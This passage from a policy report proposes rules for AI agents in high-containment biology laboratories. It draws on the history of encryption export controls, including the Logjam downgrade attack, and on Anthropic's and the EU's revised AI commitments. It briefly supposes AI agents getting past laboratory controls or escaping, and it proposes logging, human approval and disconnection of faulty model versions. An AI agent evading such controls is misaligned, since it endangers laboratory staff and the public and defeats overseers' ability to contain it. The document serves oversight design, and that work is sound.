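Foreigners had other ways to get strong encryption. An American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote a free program called PGP that spread abroad over the internet in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program's code in a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers.

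In November 1996 the White House (1996) took commercial encryption off the list of military goods. It cited widespread civilian use and the market's importance to the US economy, and argued that ordinary export controls would protect national security well enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government at first favoured products with "key recovery", which keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain, but retreated from that demand in 1998. In January 2000 the Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) let companies export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed a 30-day wait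 for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

Products built to satisfy the rule remained in use after the government revised it. Web servers had included a weak "export-grade" mode so that they could connect with exported browsers, and many operators never removed it. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker force some connections into that mode. Logjam, a similar attack announced two months later, targeted a different method of agreeing on encryption keys.

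Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, explain how Logjam worked. An attacker who could alter traffic between a browser and a server could request the export-grade mode on the browser's behalf and hide the server's answer, even though modern browsers never requested that mode themselves. The attacker still had to break the weak key, but this was easier because 92% of the vulnerable popular sites relied on one of two prime numbers. After a week of computing for each number, the researchers could break a single connection in about 70 seconds.

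Researchers scanned 539,000 popular secure websites and found that about 45,000 (8.4%) still supported the weak mode. Those sites were exposed to attack, but the scan did not measure how many were attacked. Browser makers responded by making their browsers reject short keys.

The restriction may have helped intelligence agencies for some years, though outsiders cannot judge how much. By 2015 it helped only potential attackers. The harm continued after the government repealed the rule, unlike in the two-period example, where repeal ended it.

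### How far the comparisons carry to AI in laboratories

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI is harder to control than nuclear technology was in the 1940s. Private companies lead the field, newcomers can enter it more easily, and outsiders find it harder to verify what anyone is doing. These points hold for AI in general but apply less well to high containment, because a group that wants an AI agent to experiment with the Ebola virus still needs the virus and, to work safely, trained staff and a BSL-4 building.

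| Question | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Encryption | AI in high-containment laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce material to count? | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium | Partly, since weapons need large amounts of certain chemicals | No, because microbes multiply | No | No, though inspectors can count buildings and robots |
| How many actors are there? | Governments and a limited industry | Thousands of companies | Any well-equipped laboratory | Anyone with a computer | About 3,600 laboratories, but far more people with the software |
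| Can anyone recall copies? | Inspectors can confirm that material has gone | Inspectors can watch stockpiles burn | Only if nobody has kept a vial | No | Only if the developer runs the model on its own computers |
| Can inspection see the activity? | Usually, with access | Usually, with access | Sometimes, since vaccine work looks similar | No | Inspectors can see the building, but need logs to see what the AI chose |

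There are few enough high-containment laboratories to inspect regularly. In 2024 the IAEA inspected some 1,300 nuclear sites an average of about 2.3 times each. At the same rate, the world's 110 BSL-4 laboratories would need about 250 inspections a year. Adding the 3,500 BSL-3 laboratories would raise that to about 8,300, which is unrealistic for one international body but possible for national inspectors. However, governments have not agreed to let inspectors in.

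Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material because a weapon takes kilograms of it, but this method works poorly for pathogens and AI. A scientist can take a trace of virus from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials in the freezer. SIPRI observes that there is no global standard for documenting the origin and movement of pathogen samples, although one exists for the chemical ingredients of weapons. Such a standard would help investigators trace transfers, but it could not prove that nobody had kept a sample. Advanced computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but controls on them would miss many biological design tools, which need far less computing power than the largest chatbots.

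AI models also can't be verifiably destroyed like a weapons stockpile, because once people have downloaded a model, no inspector can confirm that every copy is gone. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can still cut off a customer, much as a country can refuse to sell a reactor. This works only if other suppliers also refuse, which is why the nuclear exporters needed France's cooperation. A refused customer could carry on with a freely available model of similar ability.

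The lesson of Iraq applies almost entirely to AI in laboratories. An inspector who checks only the AI systems that a laboratory declares may miss an agent running on a server in the next room, so inspectors should be able to examine undeclared equipment. They can also check purchases, which is how inspectors exposed Iraq's biological programme. If a laboratory buys far more sample plates than its staff could fill by hand, it is probably using robots. Inspectors would still need the logs to tell whether a person or an AI agent is choosing the experiments.

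The chemical convention separates its ban from its lists, an approach that would also work well for AI. A rule could prohibit dangerous experiments whatever tool designed them, and use a list of AI systems only to decide where inspectors should look first. Members of the convention changed its lists once in their first 22 years, which would be far too slow for AI models. Trial inspections are also worth copying, and regulators could hold them now in a few willing laboratories, before any law requires them.

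Laboratories can learn from encryption that software limits need an end date as well as a start date. Keeping a tested older version of an AI model is a sensible precaution against a bad update, but it becomes a weakness, like the export-grade mode, if the old version has a known fault and an intruder or a careless operator can switch the system back to it. The export limits themselves also failed, which is a warning about any rule that depends on keeping software inside a border.

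The main argument for waiting is that people write better rules once they have seen the harm, but this is also the hardest argument to apply to AI in biological laboratories. Chemical negotiators wrote a better treaty because they had seen what gas did and how governments cheated, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that Hiroshima made the nuclear danger plain before anyone tried to control it. The dangers of a new technology may not be this clear in advance. Terrible as they were, gas attacks ended when the gas dispersed, whereas an outbreak of a virus that spreads between people might continue.

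## Writing rules that tighten, relax or expire as evidence arrives

A government can adopt a rule now that takes effect only if a danger appears, or one that ends on a fixed date unless someone makes the case for keeping it. It therefore does not have to make a permanent choice between regulating early and waiting. In principle, such rules give the protection of early regulation without leaving the government stuck with a bad rule. But these commitments are hard to keep. Anthropic and the European Union both revised major AI commitments in 2026, before the most demanding parts took effect.

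### Five ways to keep a rule open to change

A trigger rule has the form "if a named body finds that X has reached a set level, a named party must do Y within a set time". The best-known example in AI is Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023. Under it, the company would add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. It added these safeguards for some models in May 2025.

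A trigger can also end a restriction. The hold on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, for example, ends once the US Government has its guidance and review system in place. If officials are slow, the hold lasts longer, and scientists can do nothing to end it.

An expiry date ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it. This forces supporters to defend the rule, but it can end a useful one by accident. In July 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend US security rules for chemical plants, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, so the rules lapsed days after the House vote. Inspectors lost their powers over more than 3,000 sites, although nobody had shown that the rules were unnecessary.

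A rule with a scheduled review stays in force while officials reconsider it. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would make every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States screen its orders. The bill would require the Commerce Department to review and update the screening rules at least every two years. Officials could also provisionally add a dangerous sequence to the screening list between reviews.

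A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator lets people test a new technology or rule on a small scale and collects the results. S. 3741 would give NIST a year to set up a sandbox for biotechnology. In it, NIST would test safety tools, work with outside experts to try different "levels and methods of governance", and report each year on any that looked promising. Senator Cotton's office lists Ginkgo Bioworks and two DNA suppliers among the bill's supporters.

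Under the bill's timetable, however, the White House science office would have 90 days to plan improvements to federal biosecurity oversight and another 90 to start carrying them out, so the plan could be under way six months before the deadline for setting up the sandbox. The office would have to consider the sandbox's findings, but by then it might be reluctant to change its plan.

There is little evidence on whether sandboxes lead to better rules. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied a British sandbox for financial companies and found that those admitted raised about 15% more capital afterwards. This does not show that the regulator learned anything.

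The last instrument is a condition on public funding, which agencies can impose before Congress passes a law. The July policy works this way, as does the DNA screening policy that arrived 15 months late in November 2026. S. 3741 shows how a law could replace such a condition. It would keep the requirement for buyers with federal money, but a supplier that broke the screening rules could also owe up to $750,000, even if its customers had no federal money. The bill would replace existing voluntary guidance, but it has no provision for what would happen to binding funding conditions. Agencies should specify what will end a temporary condition, or scientists may have to follow two sets of rules.

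### What makes a trigger usable

Experts in AI and biology generally favor trigger, or "if-then", rules. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 workshop in Paris, where about 25 experts met and one session covered risk thresholds. The participants strongly supported if-then rules and wanted specific, measurable indicators rather than broad hypothetical scenarios. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a National Academies report also favors this approach over blanket restrictions. Anthropic's experience is a better guide than these opinions to how such rules work in practice.

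A rule that changes as evidence arrives needs a trigger that someone can measure. Anthropic (2026) found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. The company also supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

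The condition should also be one that harmless events rarely meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) gives the example of BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological attacks on cities. Naturally occurring microbes often set it off, which undermined trust in its warnings.

The person who measures whether a rule's condition has been met should not bear the burden of the response. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that reaching a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause development, which gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. A laboratory that would lose its AI agent after a certain number of errors has the same reason to classify an error as something else.

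A rule has to specify the response before its trigger is reached. Anthropic defined its early safeguards in detail but left those for the later, more dangerous levels largely undefined, intending to define them when it knew more. Its policy also contained what Williams and Freund call an "escape clause", which allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection.

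### How early the trigger has to come

Finally, a trigger has to leave enough time for the response. If a capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *m* months to come into force, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) before the rule applies. With a doubling time of four months and a rule that takes 18 months, it grows by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23, so the trigger must be set at about 4.4% of the level that people fear. If that level is tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, the government would have to start writing the rule when AI could do tasks that take about four and a half hours.

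Eighteen months is realistic, because the replacement DNA screening policy took exactly that long to go from presidential order to publication. Its requirements then phase in over another 340 days. At the same doubling time, a capability would grow more than 150-fold over the whole period.

The table shows how much a capability grows before a rule takes effect.

| Time from trigger to rule | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
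|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 5.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 35-fold | 8-fold |

The four-month figure comes from software tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. No comparable measure exists for laboratory work. The Federation of American Scientists reports that experts at a 2025 meeting saw no stable, repeatable way to track how AI changes what people can do in biology, partly because so much depends on hands-on skill and variable experiments. AI's usefulness in a high-containment laboratory may double much more slowly than every four months, or increase in sudden jumps rather than at a steady rate.

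A trigger set 4.5 doublings early will often start a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, because progress may stop before the capability becomes dangerous, or the danger may never have been real. If the trigger is so low that existing systems have already passed it, the trigger rule becomes an ordinary early rule.

The better solution is to shorten the response time by writing and testing the rule in advance. If officials can then activate it in only a month, they can set the trigger a quarter of a doubling below the feared level.

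Slow measurement uses up lead time too. Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A capability that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.7-fold in three. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin its policy called for, because its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Published research is slower still. A participant at the 2025 meeting noted that studies then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used AI models from 2022.

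### Two commitments that changed

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its stated reasons were that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. An executive also said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

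Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's move to a weaker commitment but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against biological weapons, and Williams and Freund think honesty about the company's limits is better than a promise it would not have kept. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting high risk while defending a model's release will not be. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting.

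Anthropic now sets itself public goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an automated way of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company met this goal almost three months early. Non-binding goals can produce useful work, though Anthropic chose this one and judged the result.

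On 30 November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had nonetheless stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution and not a response to an incident. This weakens the claim that a company will slow down only if it has bound itself in advance. But outsiders could not have predicted or required the pause, and Anthropic can end it at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation with testing requirements and speed limits.

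The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, that some member states had not yet set up their authorities, and that compliance would cost too much without them.

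The Commission had originally proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with the new dates only as a final deadline. Lawmakers chose the fixed dates alone, which are easier for companies to plan around. However, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone changes their design significantly, so a later start exempts more systems.

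Both commitments failed partly because preparations were unfinished. Anthropic lacked tests that could settle whether a model had crossed a line, and European companies lacked the standards. A government that adopts a trigger rule for laboratories should pay for the measurements and write the standards at the same time. Otherwise, it will probably face the same choice between enforcing a rule nobody can follow and postponing it.

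### Duties to start now

A schedule for AI in high-containment laboratories could begin with three duties that are cheap and easy to reverse.

Laboratories should register any AI system that can choose experiments or control equipment. Later rules cannot work unless the government knows where these systems are. If each of the 230 institutions on the select agent register spent 20 hours a year on registration, the total would be 4,600 hours, or less than three full-time jobs. The best objection is that the list, like an incident registry, would attract intruders. Recording only the type of system would reduce this risk but not remove it.

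Laboratories should also record which version of a model they use, keep logs of what it does, and include AI in their incident reports. Nobody can reconstruct these records after an accident, so delaying the requirement would permanently lose evidence. The main objection is that early reports will be too few and too inconsistent to learn much from, and that the paperwork will burden small laboratories. That is probably true of the first year or two, which is a reason to start with a short form.

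The government should pay for trials of AI agents using harmless material, perhaps through the sandbox in S. 3741. Without such trials, there will be no evidence to guide the later parts of the schedule. The results should count only as evidence of whether an agent obeys its limits, because success with harmless microbes could give people false confidence about dangerous ones.

Funding agencies could impose the first two duties as grant conditions, and the select agent regulators could apply them to laboratories that hold listed pathogens. Private laboratories with neither grants from these agencies nor listed pathogens would not be covered until Congress passed a law.

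### Duties that start on a trigger

Three further duties would cost more, so they should not apply until evidence shows they are needed. The numbers in the table are proposals for debate, because there is no data yet to calculate them from.

| Condition | Who measures it | Response | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten high-containment laboratories have registered AI agents that choose experiments | Select agent regulators | Each new agent must pass an independent test before it works with a pathogen | Six months |
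| Within a year, two laboratories report that the same model version got past the same kind of control | The incident centre that NIH has proposed | Every high-containment laboratory disconnects that version from its equipment until a tester confirms that the fault is fixed | 24 hours, or as soon as staff can stop safely |
| In a trial with harmless material, trained staff succeed at difficult tasks twice as often with AI as without it | NIST's AI centre, with outside biologists | AI companies limit their models' advanced biological abilities to people with biosafety credentials | One month after the result, or 1 January 2029 if nobody has completed a trial |

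Independent testing can wait for the tenth laboratory because regulators can give a handful of early users individual attention. The number of laboratories is also easier to measure than a model's capability and will probably grow more slowly. If it doubled every year, there would be about 14 laboratories when the duty began six months after the tenth, but about 28 if officials had not prepared the test in advance and needed 18 months. The main weakness of a count is that it treats all laboratories alike, although one that works with a highly transmissible virus may pose more danger than the other nine together, so the most dangerous pathogens need the separate restriction described below.

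Disconnecting a faulty model is justified because the same fault could appear at once in every laboratory that uses it. Two reports are a low threshold, but a single report might reflect one laboratory's poor installation. A laboratory might choose not to report a fault so that it can keep its own agent running. The centre could weaken this incentive by also counting faults that AI companies report, so that one laboratory's silence would not be enough to prevent disconnection.

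Limiting access to AI models would affect far more people than the other two duties, so it needs evidence about trained scientists, whom nobody has yet tested. A trial with them is feasible. If 30% of staff succeeded without AI and 60% with it, about 40 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would have to be short, because after a year the models tested would already be out of date.

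The rule sets a fixed date because opponents of the duty could otherwise block it by never funding the trial. The objection is that scientists would then face a restriction because the government had failed to fund the trial, with no evidence that the restriction was needed. This is the weakest placement in the schedule, defensible only if Congress funds the trial when it passes the rule. Congress would have to legislate anyway, since grant conditions do not bind AI companies.

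### Restrictions that lapse unless renewed

The most restrictive rules should start now and expire after two years unless regulators renew them. Until then, an AI agent should not be able to start any experiment at BSL-4, or with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, until a person has approved that particular experiment. An escape could do permanent harm, so these laboratories are the wrong place to discover how agents fail. But a permanent rule could slow vaccine research long after the agents had proved reliable elsewhere. To renew the restriction, regulators would have to publish what they had learned from the trials and from lower-risk laboratories.

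The best objection to an expiry date is that the rule might lapse through neglect, as the chemical plant rules did, where a mistake would matter most. One automatic six-month extension would protect against a missed vote, but repeated extensions would make the rule permanent in practice.

In other BSL-3 work, a person should approve each plan before the robots carry it out, and this requirement should end after three years unless regulators renew it. Approval is useful while there is little experience with AI agents, but it takes skilled people's time and may add little once the other controls have been shown to work. Regulators can judge this from the results of the flawed plans that laboratories use to test reviewers' attention. If reviewers rarely catch a fault that the checking program misses, the requirement should lapse.

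A laboratory that wanted to end human approval could manipulate that test by overloading its reviewers with plans and then presenting their mistakes as evidence that approval is useless. Regulators should therefore judge the requirement by the laboratories that give reviewers enough time to read each plan.
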